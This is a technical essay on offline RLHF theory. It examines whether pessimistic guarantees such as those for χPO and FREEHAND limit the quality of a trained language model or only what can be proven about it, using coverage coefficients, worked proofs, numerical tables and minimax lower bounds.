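# Do pessimistic RLHF bounds limit what training can produce, or only what can be proven about it?

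## Offline preference training, coverage and the two readings

A large language model takes a prompt, gives every possible response a probability, and draws one. It is first trained to predict text that people have written, and with only that training it tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including harmful and biased passages. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant remedy, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). People rank responses to the same prompt, an algorithm fits a numerical score called the reward to their rankings, and further training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skip the separate score and train the model directly on the rankings.

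Offline RLHF trains a model on a fixed set of human judgements and collects no new ones during training. Online methods keep collecting feedback on the model's current responses, which corrects errors as they appear, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) calls that costly and impractical in many settings. With a fixed data set, training can push the model towards responses unlike any that people judged. The fitted reward is little better than a guess for those responses, so the model's score can keep rising while its real quality falls. This is called overoptimization.

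Theorists have responded with pessimistic algorithms, which discount the fitted reward wherever the data are thin. They have proved that the resulting model is nearly as good as any model the data cover well. This guarantee is easy to read as a cap, meaning that the trained model can be no better than the well-covered models. A weaker reading is that it limits only what anyone can prove and implies nothing about how good the trained model actually is. Choosing between the two readings requires exact definitions.

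### From choices to a reward

A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. In the standard setup, which Huang and colleagues follow, a prompt $x$ comes from some distribution of prompts, and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generates two responses, $a$ and $b$, independently. The reference policy is usually a language model that has already been trained on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. A person then chooses the better response. The data set consists of $n$ such choices.

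The Bradley-Terry model connects the choices to a reward. It assumes that each response has a true reward $r^\star(x,a)$, a number that nobody observes, and that people choose according to

$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^\star(x,a)}}{e^{r^\star(x,a)} + e^{r^\star(x,b)}}.$$

If $a$ has reward 2 and $b$ has reward 1, people pick $a$ about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give an even split, and with a gap of 3 people pick the higher-reward response about 95% of the time. The formula can also be used to find the reward gap from people's choices. When 73 people in 100 prefer $a$, the gap is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. With many prompts and a neural network that predicts reward, the algorithm searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely.

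Adding 10 to both rewards leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) state in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that, in general, a term that depends only on the prompt has no effect on Bradley-Terry preferences. Choices therefore show how much better one response is than another to the same prompt, but not how good either is on its own. This means any number we can prove about a policy's reward must be relative to another policy's. For convenience, the numerical examples about whole policies below measure reward relative to the reference policy.

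### Coverage

The true value $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the average true reward of its responses over the distribution of prompts. A theorem about offline training compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with a comparator policy $\pi^\star$ and bounds the shortfall $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$. The comparator can be the best policy, a mediocre one or the reference policy. The person applying the theorem chooses it, and the algorithm doesn't need it as an input.

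How small the bound is depends on how often the data show the kind of response that the comparator gives. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right],$$

the average, over the policy's own responses, of how many times likelier it makes them than the reference policy does. Take one prompt with three possible responses, to which the reference policy gives probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A policy that gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has ratios of one third, 1 and 5, so its coefficient is $0.2 \times \tfrac13 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 5 \approx 2.87$. The reference policy scores exactly 1, which is perfect coverage. A policy that always gives the third response scores 10. (Some authors use the largest ratio in place of the average, Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in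 Large State Spaces*, among them. The mixed policy then scores 5.)

For the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, the number of judgements sufficient to come within $\varepsilon$ of a comparator policy is proportional to the coefficient $C^{\pi^\star}$ and to $1/\varepsilon^2$. For a policy with coefficient 10, the sufficient number is therefore roughly ten times what it would be with perfect coverage at the same accuracy.

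That guarantee assumes single-policy coverage, meaning that the data need to cover only the one comparator. Older and simpler methods have guarantees under all-policy coverage, where the multiplier is the largest coefficient of any policy the algorithm could have returned. In the example with three responses the difference is slight, since no policy has a coefficient above 10. For language it is enormous. Suppose a response is a hundred words long and the reference policy gives each successive word a probability of one half. The response then has probability $2^{-100}$, and a policy that always produces it has a coefficient of about $10^{30}$. If the class of language models is flexible enough to include anything close to that policy, the all-policy guarantee is too weak to be useful.

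### Overrating and pessimism

The need for all-policy coverage comes from a selection effect. Suppose one common response has true reward 0.8, estimated with a standard error of 0.02, and a hundred rare responses each have true reward 0.5, estimated with a standard error of 0.2. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the hundred rare estimates will be about 1.0 on average, because picking the highest favours large positive errors. An algorithm that picks the response with the highest estimate will therefore usually get a reward of 0.5, despite having ample evidence for a response worth 0.8. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) show in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that the loss from optimising an estimate is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if at least one good option is not badly underestimated. The second is the largest overestimate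 of any option, so a single large overestimate can be enough to ruin the choice. They also argue, without proving it, that most real problems carry this risk, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data contain little information about most policies of either kind.

Pessimism means choosing the policy with the best worst-case value consistent with the data. In the simplest version, the algorithm ranks responses by a lower confidence bound, the estimate minus its margin of error. With a margin of four standard errors, the common response above scores about 0.72 and the rare one with the luckiest estimate about 0.2, so the algorithm picks the common one. Jiang and Xie show that, under pessimism, the loss relative to any comparator depends only on the uncertainty about that comparator, which is why single-policy coverage is enough. A cruder version penalises the policy for straying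 from the reference policy. That penalty can itself limit what training produces, whatever the theorems prove.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that an offline method that uses its estimates directly, without pessimism, can still have guarantees. The bound depends on how well the data cover a pair of policies. The method also avoids the computationally intensive optimisation that pessimistic algorithms often need at every step.

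### A ceiling and a certification limit

Huang and colleagues write that doing as well as any well-covered policy is "effectively the best one can hope for" from purely offline data. The phrase fits two different mathematical claims.

A capability ceiling is an upper bound on the learned policy's true value, $J(\hat\pi) \le U$, that holds whether or not anyone can measure that value.

A certification limit is a claim about evidence. Let $\mathcal{R}(D)$ be the set of reward functions that the data and the stated assumptions leave open at, say, 99% confidence, and write $J_r(\hat\pi)$ for the value that the learned policy would have if $r$ were the true reward. The highest floor that anyone can prove is

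$$L = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}(D)} J_r(\hat\pi).$$

Claiming a lower bound above $L$ would mean ruling out a reward function that is consistent with the evidence. Pessimism means choosing the policy with the highest provable lower bound.

Suppose the data show that the learned policy is between 0.3 and 1.1 better than the reference policy. The certification limit is then 0.3, but the true improvement could be 0.9, three times as large, without contradicting any theorem. So a certification limit does not imply a ceiling at the same level. Nor does a ceiling on what a training procedure can produce determine what the data can certify. A procedure that always returns the reference policy has a hard ceiling of zero, yet the same data may well be enough to prove that some other policy is at least 0.8 better than the reference. When both claims concern the same policy, a correct floor cannot lie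 above a correct ceiling, so $L \le U$, but the gap between them can be of any size.

An upper bound on the shortfall, $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon$, is equivalent to a lower bound on the learned policy's value, $J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi^\star) - \varepsilon$. If the comparator is worth 0.8 and the bound is 0.2, the learned policy is worth at least 0.6. The inequality would also hold if the learned policy were worth 1.5, because the shortfall can be negative.

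The literature mixes the two readings, sometimes within a single work. In *A Tutorial*, an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, Che (2025) writes that "no algorithm can learn a policy that outperforms the behaviours present in the dataset" and later that the learned policy "cannot be guaranteed to outperform" the best policy in the data. The first statement describes a ceiling and is false if read literally, because an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same policy will beat everything in the data set on any problem where that policy happens to be the best. No algorithm can do this reliably on every problem. Che also defines the goal of learning under single-policy coverage as a learned value within $\varepsilon$ of the data-collecting policy's value in either direction. That would be a ceiling too, but the theorem that follows bounds only one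 side.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) makes the narrower claim that when the coverage coefficient is infinite, "consistent policy improvement is impossible without further assumptions". A policy could still improve by luck, or because some further assumption happens to be true.

Pessimism can still lead to a worse model. Suppose the example has a second candidate policy whose value, given the data, could be anywhere from 0.5 below the reference to 2 above it. The pessimistic algorithm rejects it in favour of the policy with the floor of 0.3. That choice gives up a much better model if the second policy's true value is 1.8, but avoids a worse one if it is −0.4. The selection rule therefore affects what training produces by an amount that depends on the problem, and a bound on the shortfall does not give this amount.

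### Who wrote the responses and who judged them

The phrase "human feedback" suggests that the data record human ability, so a policy well outside the data would do better than people. That is sometimes right, as in Che's example of autonomous driving, where human drivers typically supply the data and coverage is limited to what they did on the road.

Preference data for language models usually have a different origin. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an openly released data set, 17 models generated the responses. Each comparison paired responses from two of them, and three to five people then judged each one. The coverage coefficient compares a policy with whatever generated the responses, so here it measures distance from a mixture of 17 models. If each had supplied an equal share, any one of them would have a coefficient of at most 17. Human skill affects the responses only indirectly,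 through the text those models were trained on.

The judges also matter because their choices define the target. The true reward in the Bradley-Terry model is whatever number explains those choices. If annotators regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer has the higher true reward, and a tight bound certifies that the model is good at producing it. Annotators may not even have a stable preference to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF data sets and found that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the target can change with the choice of judges, but these were judgements about values, so the finding doesn't settle how well people compare answers to technical questions.

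A beyond-human system, as meant here, is one whose responses on some task are better than those the best people produce. Suppose the task is to plan the shortest delivery route with 200 stops, and one in every hundred routes from the reference policy is shorter than any the best human planner would find. A policy that produces only those routes, in the same proportions as the reference policy, is beyond-human and has a coverage coefficient of exactly 100. A theorem can still cover this case, though the guarantee needs a lot of data. A dispatcher with a table of distances can also tell which of two such routes is shorter, even without being able to come up with either. In a difficult chess position, however, a person may be unable to judge which of two moves is better, and more coverage does not fix that.

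If only one route in a billion beats the human planner, the coefficient is a billion. No realistic data set then supports a useful guarantee relative to the beyond-human policy, even for a model that has learned to produce such routes.

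## What the upper-bound theorems prove

Most guarantees for pessimistic training extend one short proof. Jiang and Xie give it for a learner that picks one of a few responses to a single prompt, given some ratings of each. The same steps work for whole policies and for preference data, and they show what kind of limit the guarantees set.

### The proof for lower confidence bounds

Write $R(a)$ for the true average reward of response $a$ and $R^-(a)$ for its lower confidence bound. The learner picks the response $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound. Let $b$ be any response that we want to compare it with. As long as the lower bounds are correct,

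$$\begin{aligned}
R(b)-R(\hat a) &\le R(b)-R^-(\hat a)\\
&= \big[R(b)-R^-(b)\big]+\big[R^-(b)-R^-(\hat a)\big]\\
&\le R(b)-R^-(b).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the true reward of $\hat a$ is at least its lower bound, so replacing that reward with the bound cannot make the difference smaller. The next line adds and subtracts $R^-(b)$. Its last bracket is zero or negative because no response has a higher lower bound than $\hat a$, and dropping that bracket gives the final line.

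So the learner falls short of $b$ by at most the amount by which the lower bound underestimates $b$. This limit no longer depends on how many ratings $\hat a$ had.

The lower bounds have to be correct for all responses at once, since nobody knows before seeing the data which response the learner will pick. This requirement widens the margins of error only modestly. For $n$ ratings between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $\delta$ is the maximum probability that the true mean falls outside it. With a thousand responses and a total failure probability of 1%, each response gets a $\delta$ of 0.001%, and its margin is about 50% wider than it would be for a single response at 1%.

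If the margin for $b$ is $m(b)$, the true reward of $b$ is at most $m(b)$ above the estimate and the lower bound is exactly $m(b)$ below it. The gap between them is at most $2m(b)$. Since this holds for every $b$, the inequality rearranges to

$$R(\hat a)\;\ge\;\max_b\big[R(b)-2m(b)\big].$$

This guarantee limits $R(\hat a)$ only from below, because the only fact the proof uses about $\hat a$ is that its true reward is at least its lower bound.

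### Three responses, two of them rated

Suppose people rate responses directly on a scale from 0 to 1. Response A has 6,000 ratings, B has 60 and C has none, and each estimate happens to equal the true value. The margins below come from Hoeffding's inequality, and each holds with a probability of about 98.4%.

| Response | True value | Ratings | Margin | Lower confidence bound | True value minus two margins |
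|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 6,000 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.85 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.95 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

The learner picks B and gets its true value, 0.85. Before seeing any ratings, someone who knew the true values and the numbers of ratings could have guaranteed only 0.56, the highest figure in the last column. That floor comes from A, which the learner did not pick. Once the ratings are in, B's lower confidence bound gives a better floor of 0.65, which is 0.20 below its true value. A developer could report this floor because computing it doesn't require the true values.

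The theorem limits the learner's shortfall relative to A to 0.04. The actual shortfall is $0.60-0.85=-0.25$, so the learner ends up 0.25 above A. Anyone who read the bound as a cap would have expected it to end up within 0.04 of A.

This learner never picks C. C has no ratings, so its best lower bound is the bottom of the scale, and both other responses have higher lower bounds. The learner loses 0.10 relative to the best available response. The selection rule causes this loss, and the theorem does not imply it.

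The example makes pessimism look slightly better than it is, because it assumes the estimates equal the true values, which they rarely do. If the ratings are votes for or against, then about 7% of the time B's 60 votes come out low enough that the learner picks A. It then gets 0.60, which is still above the guaranteed 0.56. The theorem doesn't distinguish these runs from the others, where the learner gets 0.85.

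### From single responses to policies

A policy spreads probability over many responses, but the proof hardly changes. Jiang and Xie replace each response's lower bound with a lower bound on the policy's value: the estimated value minus an error that grows with the policy's coverage coefficient. The learner picks the policy with the highest result, $\hat\pi$, and the same three lines give

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\big[J(\pi)-\text{error}(C^\pi)\big],\qquad \text{error}(C^\pi)\propto\sqrt{C^\pi/n}.$$

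The example with three responses has this form. Of the 6,060 ratings, 6,000 went to A and 60 to B, so the policy that always gives A has a coefficient of 1.01 and the policy that always gives B has a coefficient of 101. The ratio of the coefficients is 100, its square root is 10, and B's margin is ten times A's.

The maximum is taken over every policy in the class, so a mediocre policy that the data cover well can supply a useful floor, as A did, even if the data barely cover the best policy. Taking the maximum requires the underlying bound to hold for all comparators at once. Some theorems fix one comparator in advance, so their floor refers to that policy alone.

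The learner needs to know $C^\pi$ to subtract the error. For a language model answering a single prompt, the learner can compute the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for any response. But in problems where each action changes what happens next, such as treating a patient over several months, the coefficient depends on how the world responds, which nobody knows. Jiang and Xie describe a method in which the learner keeps every value function (a prediction of future reward from each situation) that fits the data acceptably, and scores each policy by the least favourable of them. This gives a guarantee of the same form without computing the coefficient.

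### The guarantee for χPO

These bounds assume that the learner observes rewards. Huang and colleagues prove a comparable result for preference data, where the learner observes only choices. Their algorithm, χPO (χ²-Preference Optimization), changes one line of DPO.

In DPO, every policy implies a reward for each response, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\beta$ is a number the user sets. Training looks for the policy whose implied rewards best explain people's choices. χPO uses $\beta\,(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}+\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$ instead. Making a response a thousand times more likely than under the reference raises its implied reward by about $7\beta$ in DPO and about $1{,}000\beta$ in χPO, so a χPO policy moves far from the reference only if the choices support a very large reward. The objective therefore caps how far the ratio can rise, separately from the theorem.

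Define

$$s=V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of judgements, $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class, $R_{\max}$ the range of the true reward and $V_{\max}$ a limit on how far apart a policy's implied rewards can be. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every comparator $\pi^\star$ at once and up to a constant factor,

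$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\; s\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}}+\beta\,C^{\pi^\star}+\frac{s^2}{\beta}.$$

The term $s\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}}$ is the error in estimating the comparator's reward from data that the reference policy generated. The term $\beta C^{\pi^\star}$ is the bias from penalising policies for their distance from the reference, which lowers the comparator's score by this amount. The term $s^2/\beta$ is the most by which the algorithm can still overrate its chosen policy after applying the penalty.

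That last term explains why χPO needs coverage of only one policy. The algorithm may overrate the learned policy by about $s\sqrt{\hat C}$, where $\hat C$ is the learned policy's own coefficient, and this could be huge. But the penalty, $\beta\hat C$, grows faster. The difference $s\sqrt{\hat C}-\beta\hat C$ is at most $s^2/(4\beta)$, which it reaches when $\sqrt{\hat C}=s/(2\beta)$. So $\hat C$ disappears from the bound, just as the number of ratings of $\hat a$ did in the earlier proof.

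The theorem needs three assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The policy class contains the policy that would be best under the true reward after subtracting the penalty. Huang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to assuming that the true reward lies in the class of implied rewards.
- The implied rewards are bounded by $V_{\max}$. A developer can measure this quantity and control it by clipping.

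The choice of $\beta$ determines which comparator gets the best guarantee. For a comparator with coefficient $C$, the bound is smallest when $\beta=s/\sqrt C$, and all three terms then equal $s\sqrt C$. Someone without a specific comparator can set $\beta=s$, which makes the bound proportional to $sC$ for distant policies. The table shows the sum of the three terms for a comparator with $C=100$ and for the reference policy.

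| Setting | Comparator with $C=100$ | Reference policy, $C=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=s/10$, tuned to $C=100$ | $30s$ | $11.1s$ |
| $\beta=s$, no comparator in mind | $111s$ | $3s$ |

Tuning for the distant policy improves that floor almost fourfold but weakens the floor relative to the reference policy by about the same factor. When the policy class is built from a set of reward functions, one value of $\beta$ gives the better rate for every comparator at once. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find this $\beta$ from data, because it depends on every policy's true value and coverage.

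The number of judgements needed grows with $s^2$, which contains the factor $e^{4R_{\max}}$. If the true reward ranges over 3 units, so that people prefer the best response to the worst about 95% of the time, this factor is about 160,000. The paper attributes the exponential to the Bradley-Terry model. When one response is much better than another, almost everyone chooses it, and a few hundred choices are hardly enough to distinguish a reward gap of 6 from a gap of 8.

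The factor $\log|\Pi|$ is worse. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that is about 11 billion. This count is crude, since many settings give nearly the same policy, but the theorem still does not give a usable numerical floor for a real language model. It is useful for showing how the bound depends on coverage and the amount of data.

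### Which policies can be the comparator

The χPO bound holds for any comparator policy, including one outside the class being trained. Other results differ on this point, and the choice of comparator affects what the floor means.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take the optimal policy as the comparator but note that any other policy can replace it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response, so learning the reward means learning one weight per feature. For a language model, the features would usually be the outputs of the pre-trained network with its last layer removed. Their algorithm finds the weights that best explain the choices, draws a region around them that contains the true weights with high probability, and picks the policy with the best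 worst-case value over that region. The policy's shortfall against a comparator that the data cover shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$.

They also show that pessimism can improve what the learner achieves. In a problem with four responses and a suitable sampling distribution, a learner that trusts the best-fitting weights has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 however much data it gets, while the pessimistic learner's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The pessimistic algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network. They regard the usual penalty for moving away from the original model as a heuristic substitute, and their theorem as a rationale for that penalty.

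Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It allows any class of reward functions that contains the true one, and any target policy as comparator. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps the reward functions that explain the choices almost as well as the best one does. For each policy, it finds the reward function in that set under which the policy does worst relative to a reference distribution of responses. It then returns the policy with the best worst case, which is the policy that maximises the quantity $L$ from the definition of the certification limit.

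Their bound on the shortfall is proportional to a coefficient that measures how badly a reward function can misjudge the comparator, relative to the reference, if it is nearly right on the data. When the comparator is the reference policy itself, the coefficient is zero, and the theorem reduces to

$$J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The guarantee has no margin of error because preferences only reveal differences in reward. The reference policy scores exactly 0 relative to itself under every reward function, so the policy with the best worst case must score at least 0 under every reward function in the set, including the true one. If the learner has to estimate the reference policy's average reward from samples, the guarantee has a small error of order $1/\sqrt n$. The paper describes the search for the best worst case as computationally hard in general and suggests replacing the set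 of reward functions with a penalty in practice.

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies its coverage condition only to the optimal policy. The condition limits how many times more likely any trajectory can be under that policy than under the policy that collected the data. A trajectory is a full sequence of situations and actions, which for a language model is a whole response. The paper argues for a new algorithm, APPO, because the version of FREEHAND for unknown environments requires a nearly intractable nested optimisation, even though it needs less unlabelled data than APPO.

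When the comparator is the optimal policy, the shortfall can no longer be negative, and a small bound means that the learned policy is close to optimal. The optimum also caps the learned policy's value, but only trivially, since no policy can do better than the best. The condition can be hard to meet because the best response may be extremely rare under the data-collecting policy. A theorem that accepts any comparator then still gives a floor on the learned policy's value, relative to some weaker policy.

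### What rare responses cost

Suppose a policy always gives a response that has probability one in a million under the reference policy. Its coverage coefficient $C$ is then $10^6$. By the χPO theorem, with constants dropped and $\beta$ tuned to this policy, about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of it, which is $10^8$ comparisons for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

The formula reflects the fact that estimating a reward to within 0.1 takes on the order of a hundred observations. A response that turns up once in a million draws appears about 200 times in $10^8$ comparisons, since each comparison contains two responses. With many prompts, the learner does not need 200 copies per prompt, because the reward function it fits generalizes across prompts. How well it generalizes depends on the class of reward functions, which enters the bound through $\log|\Pi|$.

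| Probability under the reference policy | Coefficient $C$ | Comparisons for $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\beta$ tuned | Comparisons for $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\beta$ not tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10^2$ | $10^4$ | $10^6$ |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10^4$ | $10^6$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10^6$ | $10^8$ | $10^{14}$ |

The last column follows from the bound for $\beta=s$, where the number of comparisons grows with $C^2$.

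Suppose the data stay fixed at a million comparisons and the rare response is 0.3 better than the reference policy's average. If its probability is one in 10,000, the error is about 0.1 and the floor is 0.2 above the reference. At one in a million, the error is about 1, larger than the improvement, so this comparator gives no useful floor. The best floor then comes from some more ordinary policy, possibly the reference policy itself. The response is equally good in both cases, but in the second the bound no longer guarantees any of its improvement.

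Matching proofs show that no algorithm can guarantee substantially more under the same assumptions, though stronger assumptions can improve the guarantee.

### Responses that the data cover but never contain

A probability ratio does not reflect any relationship between responses. If the reward depends on a few known features, judgements of some responses are informative about others, and coverage depends on whether the data vary along those features. Jiang and Xie show that a coefficient based on feature directions can be finite even when the probability ratio is infinite. Estimating a policy's average value only requires the data to cover the direction of the policy's average feature vector.

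With preference data, the natural version uses differences between the two responses that people compared. Let $\phi$ be a response's list of features and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $(\phi_a-\phi_b)(\phi_a-\phi_b)^\top$ over the comparisons. The coefficient of a policy with average features $\bar\phi$, measured from a reference point $v$, is

$$(\bar\phi-v)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\bar\phi-v).$$

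This is the square of the coverage factor that Zhu and colleagues use, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to it.

Suppose answers to a technical question have two features, each 0 or 1: whether the answer cites a source and whether it includes a worked example. The reference policy gives plain answers $(0,0)$, answers with a source $(1,0)$ and answers with an example $(0,1)$, each a third of the time. It never gives an answer with both. The true reward is 0 for a plain answer, plus 1 for a source and 2 for an example.

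An answer with both a source and an example has features $(1,1)$ and an infinite probability ratio. Measured from the reference policy's average, $v=(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, its feature coefficient is 4, while each of the three kinds of answer in the data has a coefficient of 1. So the data cover the unseen answer, but getting equally close to it takes about four times as many comparisons as getting close to an answer that people have judged many times. People's comparisons with plain answers show that a source adds 1 and an example adds 2, and the learner adds the two to estimate the reward of an answer with both.

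The reference policy's average reward is 1, and its best answer is worth 2, an improvement of 1. The unseen answer is worth 3, an improvement of 2. With enough data, the provable floor on improvement approaches 2, which is more than the improvement from any response in the data set. The certification limit therefore depends on both the data and the assumptions about how reward varies, not on the quality of the best response in the data alone.

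The lower bound can fail if the assumption is wrong. Suppose answers with both a source and an example have a true reward of 0.5 because people dislike their length. The comparison probabilities stay the same as before, because no comparison involves such an answer, so more data of the same kind will never reveal the mistake. The learner will give these long answers with a supposed lower bound close to 2 above the reference, but its true value will be 0.5 below the reference.

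The data in this example can test some of the assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people choose an answer with an example over one with a source about 73% of the time, and a very different figure would refute the model. But these comparisons cannot show that the features' effects on reward are not additive, because the three kinds of answer differ in reward by two independent amounts, and two feature weights can match any such amounts.

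A cautious analyst could include a third feature that is 1 only when an answer has both of the others. This feature never varies in the data, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the coefficient of the unseen answer becomes infinite. Pessimism then favours answers that appear in the data, and the floor falls from 2 to 1 even though the data and the true reward have not changed. The coefficient that Zhan and colleagues use also depends on the class of reward functions. It can be small for a restricted class, and it grows to the square root of the largest probability ratio when the class contains every function.

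Assuming only that the class approximately contains the true reward reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Jiang and Xie explain that the approximation error then adds a term to the bound. We can estimate this error for responses in the data, but for an answer nobody has judged, the estimate has to rest on something else, such as experience with similar tasks or a theory of what makes answers good.

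Under single-policy coverage, the data can leave most policies uncovered. But in Jiang and Xie's theorem for multi-step problems, the function class must still contain the true value function of every policy the algorithm might choose. Otherwise, the lower bound on some policy could be wrong, and the algorithm might choose that policy because of the error. Only the comparator needs a stronger condition, that applying one step of the environment to any function in the class gives another function in the class. This condition makes the comparator's lower bound tight.

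## What the lower-bound theorems prove

Huang and colleagues remark that matching the well-covered policies is about the most one can hope for. This is a claim about every possible algorithm. An upper bound on one algorithm's shortfall cannot support it, so it needs minimax lower bounds. A minimax lower bound proves that every algorithm falls short by some amount on at least one problem in a class. The hard problem can differ between algorithms, so the proof does not rule out that some algorithm does very well on the problem we actually face.

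### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and people have rated one response so often that we know its reward is 0.6. Another possible response never appears in the data. Its reward is 0 in the bad world and 1 in the good world.

The data are identical in the two worlds, so a learner must behave the same way in both. It can choose only the probability $q$ that it assigns to the unseen response. Its return, or average reward, is $0.6(1-q)$ in the bad world and $0.6+0.4q$ in the good one. The best policy gets 0.6 in the bad world and 1 in the good one. The learner's regret, its shortfall from the best policy in the same world, is therefore $0.6q$ in the bad world and $0.4(1-q)$ in the good one.

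| $q$ | Return, bad world | Return, good world | Regret, bad world | Regret, good world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

No learner can guarantee a return above 0.6, because the bad world is always possible and no learner gets more than 0.6 there. Only the pessimistic learner, with $q=0$, guarantees 0.6. But a learner with $q=1$ gets 1 in the good world, so 0.6 limits the return that can be guaranteed, not the return a learner can achieve. Even when the true return of the learner with $q=1$ is 1, the highest lower bound that can be proven for it is 0.

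If the covered response is worth $c$, the smallest possible worst-case regret is $c(1-c)$, reached at $q=1-c$. Even infinitely many ratings of that response would not reduce this regret, which is largest at $c=0.5$, where it equals 0.25.

An extra assumption about the unseen response could raise the guarantee, as it did for the answers with both a source and an example. Without such an assumption, someone who thinks the good world is more than 60% likely would still expect the highest return from $q=1$, but choosing it is a bet with no guarantee.

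Huang and colleagues give an example of the same kind for preference data. The reference policy produces a safe response half the time and each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. It spends the rest of its probability on a worthless response. The safe response has reward 0.5. One rare response has reward 1 and the other reward 0, and the learner does not know which. The comparisons contain $2n$ responses, so for large $n$ they include neither rare response about 13% of the time. The learner then has no evidence about which rare response is better, and Huang and colleagues call it "hopeless" to compete with the good one.

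χPO can still compete with the safe response, coming within about $1/\sqrt n$ of its reward. In the runs where the data mislead DPO, it gives too much probability to the wrong rare response, so it does worse than the safe response by a constant amount for every $\beta$ up to $1/(2\ln n)$. DPO's loss relative to the safe response therefore comes from the algorithm, while the loss relative to the good rare response comes from the data. A learner that happened to guess the good rare response would still get a reward of 1.

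The two worlds also show why it is hard to improve on the roughly $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons that suffice for χPO. Suppose the reference policy gives the uncertain response probability $1/C$, and that response's reward is either $\varepsilon$ below or $\varepsilon$ above that of the common response. Telling the two cases apart takes about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, because the uncertain response rarely appears in the data. With far fewer, any learner has a regret of about $\varepsilon/2$ or more in one of the cases. Huang and colleagues believe, based on earlier work, that their bound is optimal in general for problems of this simple kind.

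### Optimistic rules pass the same test

The lower bound doesn't imply that pessimism is the right response to it. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied a learner that has $n_i$ noisy ratings of each option $i$ and must pick one option. The true averages lie between 0 and 1. They proved that for any fixed numbers of ratings, every rule for picking an option has, on some problem, an expected regret of at least

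$$c\,\max_m\sqrt{\frac{\max(1,\log m)}{n_m}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and the options are in order from the fewest ratings to the most. Taking $m=1$ gives $c/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of ratings of the rarest option. The logarithm matters when many options are about equally rare, since one of them is then likely to have a misleading estimate. The proof puts a probability distribution over problems. No rule's worst regret can be smaller than the average regret of the best rule for that distribution, so a well-chosen distribution gives the bound.

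If the rarest option has a coverage coefficient of $C$, then $n_{\min}=n/C$ and the lower bound is $c\sqrt{C/n}$. The pessimistic guarantee depends on $C$ and $n$ in the same way when the comparator is that option.

Xiao and colleagues then considered rules that adjust each estimate by $\alpha/\sqrt{n_i}$ and pick the option with the highest result. A negative $\alpha$ gives the pessimistic rule, which uses lower confidence bounds. With $\alpha=0$ the rule is greedy and trusts the estimates. A positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule, which uses upper confidence bounds and so favours options with few ratings. Optimism is normal when a learner can collect more data, because trying an uncertain option gives information about it, but offline it looks like a mistake. Even so, they proved that every rule in this range has a worst-case regret of at most

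$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

for $k$ options, where $\delta$ sets the width of the margins. This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so the pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are all nearly minimax optimal.

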